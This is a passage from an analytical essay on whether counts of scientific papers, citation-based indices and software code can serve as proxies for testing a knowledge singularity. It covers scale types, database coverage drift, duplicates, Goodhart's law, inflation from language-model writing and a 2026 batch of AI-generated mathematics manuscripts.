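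Their correlations compare different people, whereas a singularity test uses series that run through time, and any two rising series correlate. Scientific papers and plastic waste, for example, have both grown for decades. Comparing growth rates, or comparing countries or fields within a single year, is more informative. Even then, a disagreement between two proxies does not alone show which one is wrong, or whether "knowledge" is a single quantity.

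Measures can improve on the judgements they start from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. They then found that it was more consistent than touch, since samples of one material all melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why the thermometer worked. Nobody has yet found a regularity like the constant melting point for checking measures of knowledge.

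Researchers often publish a measure without evidence of construct validity, that is, evidence that it measures what it is meant to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI language models. About 78 per cent of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

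### Ratio scales and interval scales

A growth rate is a percentage, which is meaningful only on some scales. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary. Lengths and counts are ratio scales.

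A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is 100 per cent growth in Celsius, 36 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.5 per cent in kelvin. Only the kelvin figure is a meaningful growth rate, because only kelvin starts from a true zero. Stevens also restricted logarithms to ratio scales, which have a true zero, and fitting a power law takes the logarithm of every reading.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme since it appeared. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise software designers for using it as a guide to statistical methods without addressing the classical objections. For growth rates, however, simple arithmetic shows that the position of zero matters. Suppose a quantity grows at a steady 4 per cent a year, from 100 to about 223 over twenty years, and someone adds 100 to every reading. The recorded growth rate then rises from 2.0 to 2.8 per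 cent over the period, so the misplaced zero makes exponential growth look faster than exponential.

Cumulative counts often have the opposite fault. A database that starts its running total at zero leaves out everything that existed before it opened. If the true stock grows at a constant 4 per cent a year, the running total grows at 12 per cent a year after ten years and 7 per cent after twenty, so growth appears to slow when it hasn't.

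Time needs less justification as a measure than a count does. Calendar dates form only an interval scale, because year zero is a convention, but the power law uses $t_c - t$, which is a length of time and has a true zero.

Papers, devices and lines of code are all counts, so each is a ratio scale *for papers, devices or lines of code*. That does not make it a ratio scale for knowledge or technology. Twice as many papers may or may not be twice as much knowledge, and the answer depends on how the two are related. (Other candidates fail earlier: many scales of AI capability have an arbitrary zero, and an index that stops at 100 can't diverge at all.)

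### From the hidden quantity to the count

Let $X$ be the hidden quantity and $Y$ the proxy, and suppose that $X$ follows the power law $X = A(t_c - t)^{-\gamma}$. The simplest relation beyond strict proportion is a power, $Y = X^{\theta}$ with $\theta$ positive. Substituting gives

$$Y = A^{\theta}(t_c - t)^{-\gamma\theta}$$

The critical date stays the same, but the exponent becomes $\gamma\theta$. If knowledge grows hyperbolically with $\gamma = 1$ and the count rises as the square root of knowledge ($\theta = 0.5$), the count has an exponent of 0.5. A tester therefore can't recover $\gamma$ or the feedback exponent $\varphi$ from the count without an independent estimate of $\theta$.

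This is another reason to be careful about fixing the exponent at 1. The proxy's growth rate is $g_Y = \gamma\theta/(t_c - t)$, but a hyperbolic fit treats $1/g_Y$ as the number of years left. With $\gamma = 1$ and fifty years to go, $1/g_Y$ is 25 years if $\theta = 2$ and 100 years if $\theta = 0.5$.

A logarithmic relation does much more damage:

$$Y = \log X = \log A - \gamma\log(t_c - t)$$

This still goes to infinity at $t_c$, but extremely slowly. In the synthetic case, the hyperbola diverges in 2050, and the straight line in the table equals the hyperbola's logarithm in 2000 and 2020.

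| Date | $X$ | $\ln X$ | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2010 | 125 | 4.83 | 4.86 |
| 2020 | 167 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 2030 | 250 | 5.52 | 5.37 |
| 2040 | 500 | 6.21 | 5.63 |
| 2049 | 5,000 | 8.52 | 5.86 |
| One day before $t_c$ | 1.8 million | 14.4 | 5.88 |

One day before the singularity, the logarithm is only about three times its value in 2000. Fitting a power law directly to such a proxy is also a mistake, because changing the unit of $X$ adds a constant to $Y$, which makes $Y$ an interval scale rather than a ratio scale. With the numbers above, a straight line through the exact values of $1/g_Y$ for 2000 and 2020 reaches zero in 2060, or in 2075 if the tester records $X$ in units ten times as large. A tester who knows the proxy is a logarithm should convert it back to $X$ before fitting.

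The logarithm can also run the other way, with knowledge as the logarithm of the count. If papers grow exponentially, $P = P_0e^{rt}$, then

$$K = \log P = \log P_0 + rt$$

and knowledge grows along a straight line. Sandberg mentions a rule of this kind, Rescher's law, for first-rate scientific findings as a function of investment. Under such a rule, exponential growth in papers would mean that the percentage growth of knowledge was *falling*, and for knowledge to grow exponentially, papers would have to grow double exponentially.

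The next table collects these cases. It also includes the yearly flow of a stock and a proxy with a ceiling.

| Proxy | If $X$ follows a power law towards $t_c$ | If $X$ grows exponentially at rate $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X^{\theta}$ | Same date, exponent $\gamma\theta$ | Exponential at rate $\theta r$ |
| $\log X$ | Same date, nearly straight until close to it | Straight line |
| $e^X$ | Same date, steeper than any power law | Double exponential |
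| Yearly flow, $dX/dt$ | Same date, exponent $\gamma + 1$ | Exponential at rate $r$ |
| $X/(1+X)$ | Rises to a ceiling of 1 | S-shaped, with a ceiling of 1 |

No entry in the right-hand column reaches infinity at a finite date, so a tester can misjudge the relation quite badly without creating a singularity. The one exception is a ratio whose denominator can reach zero. For example, the number of households with a telephone divided by the number without one goes to infinity on the day the last household gets a phone.

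All of this assumes that the relation stays the same from year to year. If it drifts, write the proxy as $Y = c(t)X^{\theta}$, where $c$ covers everything that changes in the counting. Its growth rate is then

$$g_Y = \theta g_X + g_c$$

Any growth in $c$ shows up as growth in the proxy. If $c$ changes at a constant percentage rate, exponential growth still looks exponential but at a different rate, whereas if the growth of $c$ speeds up, the proxy shows a false acceleration.

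### Coverage

Databases record only part of what exists, and that share changes over time. Suppose the true number of papers published each year grows at 4 per cent, while a database's coverage rises from 50 to 90 per cent over twenty years. Wider coverage multiplies the recorded number by 1.8 over the period, which adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth, so the database shows growth of about 7 per cent a year.

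Recorded growth depends as much on how coverage rises as on how far it rises. If coverage gains two percentage points every year, its percentage growth rate declines, and recorded growth falls from 8.0 to 6.2 per cent. In the next table, coverage rises by a larger amount each year.

| Years | Coverage | True growth | Recorded growth | 1/g, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 50% to 52.5% | 4% | 5.0% | 20.1 years |
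| 5–10 | 52.5% to 60% | 4% | 6.7% | 15.0 years |
| 10–15 | 60% to 72.5% | 4% | 7.8% | 12.8 years |
| 15–20 | 72.5% to 90% | 4% | 8.3% | 12.0 years |

The best-fit straight line through the four values of $1/g$ reaches zero about 38 years after the start, or 18 years after the last reading. The fit therefore implies a critical date even though the underlying growth is an ordinary exponential.

Coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if it starts at 50 per cent, its growth can at most double the count. That hardly matters in a series that grows a thousandfold, but in a short series even a tiny change in coverage can make exponential growth look hyperbolic. If coverage stayed at 50 per cent for ten years and then rose to a little over 53 per cent, the count of an exponentially growing quantity would accelerate as much as the synthetic hyperbola did between 2000 and 2020.

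Michels and Schmoch (2011), in *Growth of Science and Database Coverage*, measured the effect in the Web of Science, a large commercial index of scientific journals. The number of articles in it grew by 37 per cent between 2000 and 2008. They sorted the journals into those that the index already covered in 2000, those founded recently (with a volume number of 10 or lower), older journals that it had added since, and journals that it had dropped and later readmitted. Articles in the first two groups accounted for 20 percentage points of the growth, which they took to be the growth of science. The other two groups contributed the remaining 17 points, which they put down to wider coverage. In annual terms, growth of 4.0 per cent shrinks to 2.3. (The abstract of the journal version, Michels and Schmoch (2012), in *The growth of science and database coverage*, gives total growth of 34 per cent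 and attributes "17 % of this growth" to old journals. Read literally, that would be only about 6 points, but the earlier paper's breakdown is explicit.)

The split is approximate because the volume limit of 10 is a judgement call. Michels and Schmoch had hoped to derive a simple correction factor from a stable core of journals, but the core shrank, in medicine by 16 per cent over the eight years, because journals enter and leave the index according to how often other papers cite them. A tester could follow a fixed set of journals, but that would miss new fields, where a singularity hypothesis predicts growth.

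Coverage can also fall. Larsen and von Ins (2010), in *The rate of growth in scientific publication and the decline in coverage*, studied publication from 1907 to 2007, a period in which the Science Citation Index came to cover a shrinking share of the literature. They found no sign that growth had slowed in the previous fifty years, and noted that conference proceedings, open archives and home pages were growing fast. An index that leaves out fast-growing kinds of publication understates growth and could hide a real acceleration.

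### Units and duplicates

Counting also assumes that every item is worth the same. The OECD's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed* criticises paper counts for treating every paper as an equal unit of knowledge. Differences between papers don't distort a growth rate if the mixture stays the same, because the average cancels out, but a change in the average does. In the Web of Science, the number of articles grew by 37 per cent between 2000 and 2008 while the average article grew from 7.0 to 7.4 pages, so the number of pages grew by about 45 per cent. Neither figure is the correct growth rate for knowledge, but the gap between them roughly indicates how much the choice of unit matters.

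Duplicates work the same way. A preprint and its journal version are two records of one piece of research. If a merged database holds each paper 1.2 times on average at the start of a twenty-year period and 1.8 times at the end, duplication adds 2 percentage points a year to the measured growth rate. Whether counting a copy is an error depends on the hidden quantity. In the phase-transition conjecture, a second copy of a device should be counted because it adds to technology, but a second copy of a paper adds nothing to what humanity knows.

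### Goodhart's law

People can also change a count on purpose. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once central banks used them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British higher education.

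HEPI's *When university metrics backfire*, from a British higher-education think tank, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios and match their research topics to what they think journals want. Such behaviour can raise the number of papers without adding knowledge. A constant share of papers written only to meet a target, however large, would not change the growth rate of the count, but a rise in that share from 10 to 40 per cent over twenty years would add 2 percentage points a year.

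How badly a measure fails depends on the gap between it and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are. When they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap and provide little information about the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dropping the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal does not change the kind of effect that occurs when extreme values of both are very rare. Even the weak form is a problem for a growth series, because the count keeps rising after the quantity it is meant to measure has stopped responding.

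A measure can remain valid even when people have an incentive to raise it. Cronbach and Meehl cite the argument that a test remains valid if coaching raises a pupil's score and schoolwork together, but is a poor measure of ability if coaching raises only the score. Likewise, a government that pays universities per paper may get more research or only more papers. Telling which requires a second indicator that nobody was paid to raise. Similarly, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) accepts an AI benchmark score only while it remains correlated with the underlying capability.

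Michels and Schmoch's page counts offer a small check on whether authors were splitting their results among more papers. Splitting should have made the average article shorter, but it became slightly longer. This is evidence against the simplest form of splitting, though authors can also divide one result among several full-length papers that repeat the same introduction and methods.

### A checklist for each candidate

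1. Name the hidden quantity, and decide whether copies add to it.
2. Check that the count has a true zero and no ceiling. If it is a running total, find out what existed before counting began.
3. Compare a sample of items from the first and last years. If the typical item has changed in size or content, estimate by how much.
4. Find the coverage at several dates, including the middle of the period. Two dates give the average drift but can't reveal whether it sped up.
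5. Estimate the average number of records per item at the same dates.
6. Write down the relation between the count and the hidden quantity, with the evidence for it. If the evidence allows both a power and a logarithm, report the result under each.
7. State whether the count is a stock or a flow.
8. Find out who gains when the count rises, and since when. Look for a change in growth at that date.
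9. Convert each drift into percentage points a year and compare the changes in these drifts with the acceleration in the series. If they are of similar size, the series can't support a critical date, however well the curve fits.

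## Counting scientific publications

Papers are the obvious proxy for scientific knowledge, because researchers publish most of their results in them and databases of papers reach back to the seventeenth century. Derek de Solla Price, the historian of science who pioneered counting them, held that the literature grows at a rate proportional to its size. This corresponds to $\varphi = 1$ in the feedback equation, which gives ordinary exponential growth with no critical date. Price expected even this growth to slow. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he pointed out that another hundredfold increase would leave more scientists than people, and he predicted an S-shaped curve that levels off.

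### Growth since the seventeenth century

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz made the most thorough attempt to check this in *Growth rates of modern science* (2020). They took yearly counts from four databases, added them up into running totals, and fitted one statistical model to all four. The usable series begin in 1670 (Dimensions), 1805 (Microsoft Academic), 1866 (Scopus) and 1905 (Web of Science), and all end in 2018. For the years before a series begins, they filled in estimates from the other series, drawing five values for each gap so that the result would reflect the uncertainty in these estimates.

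They then compared a single exponential, an S-shaped curve, and chains of exponentials, using a program to select the years when the growth rate changes. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra constant, so lower scores are better. The single exponential scored 2,019 and the S-curve 2,206, which counts against Price's ceiling, although the S-curve scored slightly better in the physical and technical sciences. Both did far worse than a chain of four exponentials, which scored −549.85. Adding a fifth segment for the Second World War improved the score by only 0.04.

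The single exponential grows at 4.10 per cent a year and doubles every 17.3 years. The next table gives the four segments. Its last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show $1/g$ and the critical date each segment would imply if growth were hyperbolic, which is the middle year plus $1/g$.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | $1/g$ | Date if hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
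| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 35 years | 1777 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | 18 years | 1866 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 27 years | 1943 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | 20 years | 2005 |

A chain of exponentials can approximate a power law, since any smooth curve looks exponential over a short enough stretch, but only if the growth rate rises at every break and $1/g$ falls along a straight line. Here the rate rises, falls and rises again, and the literature has grown more slowly since 1952 than it did between 1815 and 1881. A straight line through the four values of $1/g$ reaches zero around the year 2370, with an exponent $\gamma$ of about 20. Its slope is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it cannot be distinguished from a flat line with noise.

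Bornmann and colleagues did not fit a power law, but their last segment allows a rough test of one. If the literature were heading for a singularity in 2050, with the same average growth since 1952 as in that segment, its growth rate would have tripled from 3 per cent a year in 1952 to 9 per cent in 2018. A change that large should have led the program to add another break after 1952, but it didn't add one. A critical date of 2150 is much harder to exclude, because the growth rate would have risen only from about 4 to 6 per cent.

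Paper counts do fairly well on the mechanical items of the checklist. They have a true zero and no ceiling, and the Dimensions total leaves out very little because it starts so early. Their weak point is coverage. The growth rate rises by 1.3 percentage points, from 3.78 to 5.08 per cent, but Michels and Schmoch found that wider coverage added more than that to the growth of the Web of Science between 2000 and 2008. In the technical sciences, the fitted growth rate between 1793 and 1810 is 22.78 per cent a year, which would multiply the total by 33 in seventeen years of almost continuous war. Bornmann and colleagues don't explain this. A change in what the databases recorded seems to me more likely than real growth, but their model has no term for such a change.

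The number of papers rose because the number of researchers rose. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that individual output, with each paper divided among its co-authors, mostly fell over the twentieth century.

The hardest problem is how the number of papers relates to the amount of knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues concede that more publications may not mean more usable knowledge, and several researchers have tried to measure the content of papers directly.

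### An index built from citations

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, treat knowledge as a structure that reduces uncertainty. They compute their knowledge quantification index (KQI) from the citation network as follows.

1. Draw an arrow from each paper to every later paper that cites it. Delete duplicate citations, self-citations and citations that run backwards in time. Place one imaginary source above all the papers that have no recorded references.
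2. Give each paper a volume $V$: the number of papers that cite it, plus a share of the volume of each of those papers. A citing paper with $d$ references passes on $V/d$ to each of them.
3. For each paper $\alpha$, add up one term for every earlier paper $\beta$ that it cites, where $W$ is the total volume of the network:

$$K_\alpha = \frac{V_\alpha}{dW}\sum_{\beta}\log_2\frac{dV_\beta}{V_\alpha}$$

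4. Sum $K_\alpha$ over all papers, and repeat for each year's network.

The fraction inside the logarithm is $\beta$'s volume divided by the part of it that comes through $\alpha$. The sum equals the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. One is for the network as a loose collection of links, and the other takes the network's hierarchy into account. A paper that nobody has cited has no volume, so it adds nothing to the sum.

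Kang and colleagues applied this index to 213 million publications with 1.76 billion citations, and to 7.6 million American patents with 101 million citations. Because early citations were sparse, they calculated it only from 1920 for papers and from 1990 for patents. They fitted a straight line and an exponential to the first 70 per cent of each series and used the rest to check the forecasts. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly for both papers and patents. Within single disciplines, the index followed a series of straight lines, and they linked the changes in slope to breakthroughs. About 9 per cent of the publications accounted for 91 per cent of the index.

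A toy network helps show how much of this result is a discovery about knowledge and how much follows from the logarithm in the formula. Suppose every paper cites one earlier paper and is cited by exactly two later ones. Ten generations after the first paper, there are 2,047 papers and the index is about 8.6 bits. After twenty generations, there are 2.1 million papers and the index is about 18.6 bits. Each generation doubles the number of papers and adds roughly one bit. If every paper has $d$ references and the network otherwise grows in the same way, each doubling adds about $1 + \log_2 d$ bits.

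So a citation network that grows exponentially without changing its shape has an index that grows linearly, whatever the papers contain. The main result is close to a restatement of Price's law in different units. Someone who measured knowledge by the number of possibilities it distinguishes, $2^K$, would report exponential growth from the same data. The index also depends on the network's shape, which is why a discipline's index can have bends that its paper count lacks. The patent result may also reflect more than size, since the number of patents grew more slowly than the number of papers and the index still grew linearly.

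Like any logarithmic proxy, the KQI would stay almost straight until shortly before a critical date. Its linear growth up to 2020 is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, and Kang and colleagues did not compare the KQI with a power law.

#### How long conjectures wait for a proof

Kang and colleagues also ran a check that does not use the index, collecting 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 from a Wikipedia list and expert advice. They averaged the waiting times of conjectures proved in the same year, which left 32 values, and found no significant trend in four statistical tests.

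This check is much weaker than it looks. The waits in the list range from two years, for the art gallery problem, to 387, for Kepler's conjecture on stacking spheres, so 32 averages could easily hide a moderate trend. The list also necessarily omits unproved conjectures, so a recent conjecture can appear only if its wait was short. And a steady waiting time does not imply linear growth. If mathematicians became much more capable and cleared a backlog of old problems as a result, the average wait would rise.

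The number of proofs per decade is a more natural measure to take from the same list. The list has ten proofs each from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and nine from the 2010s. A roughly constant number per decade does mean that the cumulative total grows linearly, but a list of famous conjectures depends on what people chose to remember.

### Concepts, first-rate findings and disruption

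Staša Milojević, an information scientist, measures the range of ideas in a field instead of its number of papers. She counts the distinct phrases in the titles of a fixed number of articles from each period, assuming that a field with a wider range of ideas uses more distinct phrases. Her paper *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015) applies this method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, and finds that the periods when a field broadened often differed from the periods when its output grew.

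The fixed quota makes her measure independent of the number of papers, as critics of paper counts want. It also caps the measure, because a fixed number of titles can contain only so many phrases. The measure can therefore show that a field is broadening or stagnating, but it can't diverge. A running total of all distinct phrases could diverge, though longer titles would inflate it.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that if a field has produced $Q$ findings in all, the number that reach a given standard of quality is $Q^{\lambda}$, with a smaller $\lambda$ for a higher standard: ¾ for significant findings, ½ for important ones and ¼ for very important ones. The number of first-rate findings grows only as the logarithm of $Q$, a rule known as Rescher's law. If total findings grew at the same rate as papers after 1952, 5.08 per cent a year, important findings would grow at 2.5 per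 cent a year and very important ones at 1.2 per cent, while first-rate findings would increase by a constant number each year.

Rescher's scheme fits the intuition that great discoveries have not become a hundred times more frequent, but its exponents are conjectures. The choice among the standards below first-rate does not affect the critical date, because the count under each is a power of $Q$.

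#### The dispute over disruptiveness

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, asked whether new work replaces what came before it. They used the CD index, which sorts later papers into three groups: $n_i$ cite the paper in question but none of its references, $n_j$ cite both, and $n_k$ cite only the references. Then

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

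A score of 1 means later authors cite the paper but not its predecessors, and −1 means they always cite them together. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell by more than 90 per cent in some fields between 1945 and 2010.

Critics have found two weaknesses in the formula. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that longer reference lists can lower a paper's score. For example, a paper with $n_i = 6$, $n_j = 4$ and $n_k = 10$ scores 0.10. If $n_k$ rises to 90 because authors everywhere cite more papers, the score drops to 0.02, even though citations to the paper itself have not changed. Holst and colleagues (2024) described the second weakness in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*. A paper with no recorded references has $n_j = n_k = 0$, so a single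 citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common among older papers, often because the database failed to capture their references, and Holst and colleagues attributed the decline in disruptiveness to them.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after they account for papers without references. The size of the fall is still in doubt, and it is a good example of coverage drift creating a trend. Even if the original result holds, it matters less for the singularity hypothesis than its title suggests, because the score is an average per paper and can't exceed 1, so it can't diverge. The same study found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about constant while the average fell. Their cumulative stock therefore grew about linearly, in agreement with Kang and colleagues. Russell Funk is an author of both studies, so the two results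 are not fully independent.

### Inflation since 2023

All of these long series end by 2020, before language models could write a passable paper. Anyone who extends them now has to account for a change in how people produce papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined about two million preprints and used the wording of abstracts to identify researchers who had begun writing with a model. These researchers then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50 per cent more on servers for biology and social science. Polished prose used to go with acceptance by a journal, but it was no longer a sign of quality in the papers written with models.

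People who adopt a new tool may have been about to publish more anyway, so the causal effect is uncertain. But the possible distortion is large. If half of all authors took up language models within three years and each then wrote a third more papers, the count would grow about 5 percentage points a year faster, as much as its growth rate since 1952. This extra growth would stop once everyone had adopted the models, but until then it would look like a sharp acceleration at the end of the series, where a fitted critical date is most easily distorted.

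Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on their author lists, can produce the same illusion for longer. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, compared with about 15 years for the literature. Some of that growth may reflect better detection. If the rates are right, however, and mills account for 1 per cent of yearly output, they would account for 10 per cent in slightly under six years, and the growth of the whole count would rise from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent a year. A straight line through the two values of $1/g$ would reach zero about eight years later, falsely indicating a singularity when genuine and fraudulent output were each growing exponentially.

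Preprint servers avoid the delays of journals, but what they count can also change over time. arXiv held half a million papers in October 2008, one million at the end of 2014 and two million at the end of 2021. The first doubling took about six years and the second seven, so the total grew by around 10 per cent a year and its growth rate did not rise. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section changed what its count includes when it stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write.

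### What one manuscript counts for

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased internal model produced the results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) suggests that the day may be one of the most consequential in the history of mathematics. It would be invisible in a count of papers, because 722 manuscripts add only about three papers per million to the 213 million in Kang and colleagues' network.

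The release also shows how many different numbers one body of work can yield.

| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems put to the model | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts posted | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after the first withdrawals | 719 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
| Solved problems with a formal proof, as first reported | 127 |

The manuscripts outnumber the families because a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A tester would therefore record nearly twice as much new mathematics by counting manuscripts as by counting families, and almost six times as much as by accepting only formal proofs.

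An error can also spread through a family of related manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

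A paper's value depends on more than its correctness. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his area and found seven notable. If that share held for the whole release, about 170 manuscripts would be notable, but one specialist's reading in one field is weak evidence for that estimate. Readers also disagree about the writing. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismisses some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, finds that the ones he looked at cite other people's work better.

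Formal proofs look like the most promising unit to count. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check each step, so the standard of correctness does not depend on how much time referees have. But a formal proof can be correct without proving what the accompanying paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written proof did not match in OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so there may be two proofs where a reader would have counted one.

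Another difficulty is that formal proofs cover only some of the results. The 127 formal proofs reported in October cover 34 per cent of the 372 problems. By late November, Infobae put the share of main results with formal proofs at about 42 per cent, probably because OpenAI had kept adding proofs, as it had promised. If so, the number of formally proved results rose by nearly a quarter in under two months without any new theorems.

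The measures of content do not answer the question either. The KQI of all 722 manuscripts would be zero until somebody cited them, and their CD index would be undefined. In the list of conjectures, the average time to proof would rise because many of the solved problems had been open for decades, which would make progress look slower. Comparing the 372 solved problems with the 61 conjectures proved since 1960 would also be misleading, because the older list contains only famous conjectures, so the difference is not evidence of a sixfold leap.

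For most of the period that Bornmann and colleagues studied, a paper took somebody weeks or months, so the number of papers could not grow much faster than the number of researchers. OpenAI estimates that a result in this release took, on average, about three hours of computing with its ChatGPT Pro service. At that rate, the number of manuscripts depends mainly on how much computing a company chooses to use and how many problems it can find. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A tester could then at least track the share of a fixed set of problems that successive models solve, although that share cannot exceed 100 per cent and so could never show a singularity.

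## Counting software code

Code is an attractive second proxy for stored knowledge because people can run it to see whether it works, which they can't do with a paper. It sets out a procedure in full, without relying on what the reader already knows, and version-control software records the date of every change. But code files also contain settings, test data and text generated by other programs, and much of what programmers learn, such as why an earlier design failed, never gets into the code.

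### From lines to releases

| Unit | What it is | What can raise the count without adding function |
|---|---|---|
| Line | One line of text in a program | A wordier programming language |
| File | One document of code | Copying |
| Commit | A saved set of changes with a date and an author | Saving more often |
| Pull request | A proposal to merge changes into a project, usually after review | Splitting work into smaller proposals |
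| Repository | The home of one project and its history | Copied projects and abandoned experiments |
| Release | A packaged version for users | A faster publishing schedule |

The distortions can be very large. Dorner, Capraro and Barcomb (2020), in *Quo Vadis, Open Source?*, compared two libraries that do much the same job, one in Python with 1,113 lines in 12 files and one in Go with 60,438 lines in 207 files. They also found that one contributor had 453,380 commits in a single month, because somebody had split a large change to a database and log files into tiny pieces. After removing such outliers, they counted a little over 600,000 commits across all projects in the busiest month of the series.

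### Growth before AI

The oldest of the long time series counts lines of code. Deshpande and Riehle (2008), in *The Total Growth of Open Source*, tracked the lines that each commit added or removed in 5,122 popular open-source projects between 1995 and 2006. They couldn't tell pasted code from new code, so they ran the count twice, the second time excluding commits of more than 3,060 lines. The total doubled every 12.5 months in the full count and every 14.9 months in the reduced one.

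The faster figure is probably too fast, because a running total that starts near zero exaggerates growth at first. Lines added per month doubled about every 15 months in both counts. Deshpande and Riehle also chose projects that were popular around 2007, so projects that had flourished in the 1990s and then faded are missing from the early years of their data.

Dorner and colleagues later studied far more projects from the same database, by then called Open Hub. An updated version of their study covers 172,833 projects up to the end of 2020. They found that lines, commits and contributors grew exponentially until about 2009, peaked in 2013 and then declined. By the end of 2020, projects were adding lines at the same rate as in 2005.

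*Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) found "remarkably regular exponential growth" in Software Heritage, an archive that tries to collect all public source code. From 1999 onwards, the number of original commits doubled about every 30 months and the number of original files about every 22 months. At that rate, commits would have roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2018, while Open Hub showed a decline.

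Differences in coverage are the most likely explanation. Software Heritage mirrored all of GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Dorner and colleagues suspected that Open Hub under-represented newer and smaller projects, and about half of its entries had no activity data. Their outlier filter also removed 38 per cent of all lines. Because the filter used the same threshold for every year, it may have removed more from later years, when the largest projects were bigger. The Software Heritage series is more trustworthy, but it may be missing projects that vanished before the archive began in 2015, which would exaggerate growth.

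Steady exponential growth over two decades is fair evidence against a near singularity in this measure. If commits had been heading for a singularity in 2030 with the same average growth, their growth rate would have risen from about 17 per cent a year in 1999 to about 45 per cent in 2018, instead of staying constant. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) repeats both doubling times but takes them from the 2019 study, so it does not extend the record.

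### Removing copies

Programmers often copy code, so these results depend on how the archive handles duplicates. The archive computes a checksum for each file, a long number determined entirely by the file's contents. Identical files have the same checksum, so the archive stores them once, even if their names differ. A folder is a list of names and checksums, and has its own checksum. A commit combines the checksum of the project's main folder with an author, a time and a description. If someone copies an entire project, every checksum is already in the archive, so the copy adds no files or commits.

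Rousseau and colleagues then went through the commits in date order and counted each file only at its first appearance. This separates the growth of code from the growth of the archive. In February 2018 the archive held 3.98 billion distinct files from 46.4 million sources, and by 2019, according to *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019), it held almost 6 billion from over 85 million. Much of that increase came from archiving more sources.

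The method removes only exact copies. If someone changes one character, the file has a new checksum and counts as original. How much copying there is depends heavily on the definition:

- For whole files, *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study by Lopes and colleagues, in which 70 per cent of the code on GitHub consisted of clones of earlier files.
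- For passages within Java projects, *Jupyter Notebooks on GitHub* (2020) cites a figure of 5 to 10 per cent of the code, in those projects that had any clones.
- In a set of C projects, the same review gives 1.0 per cent of lines for exact copies and 8.4 per cent once edited copies count too.

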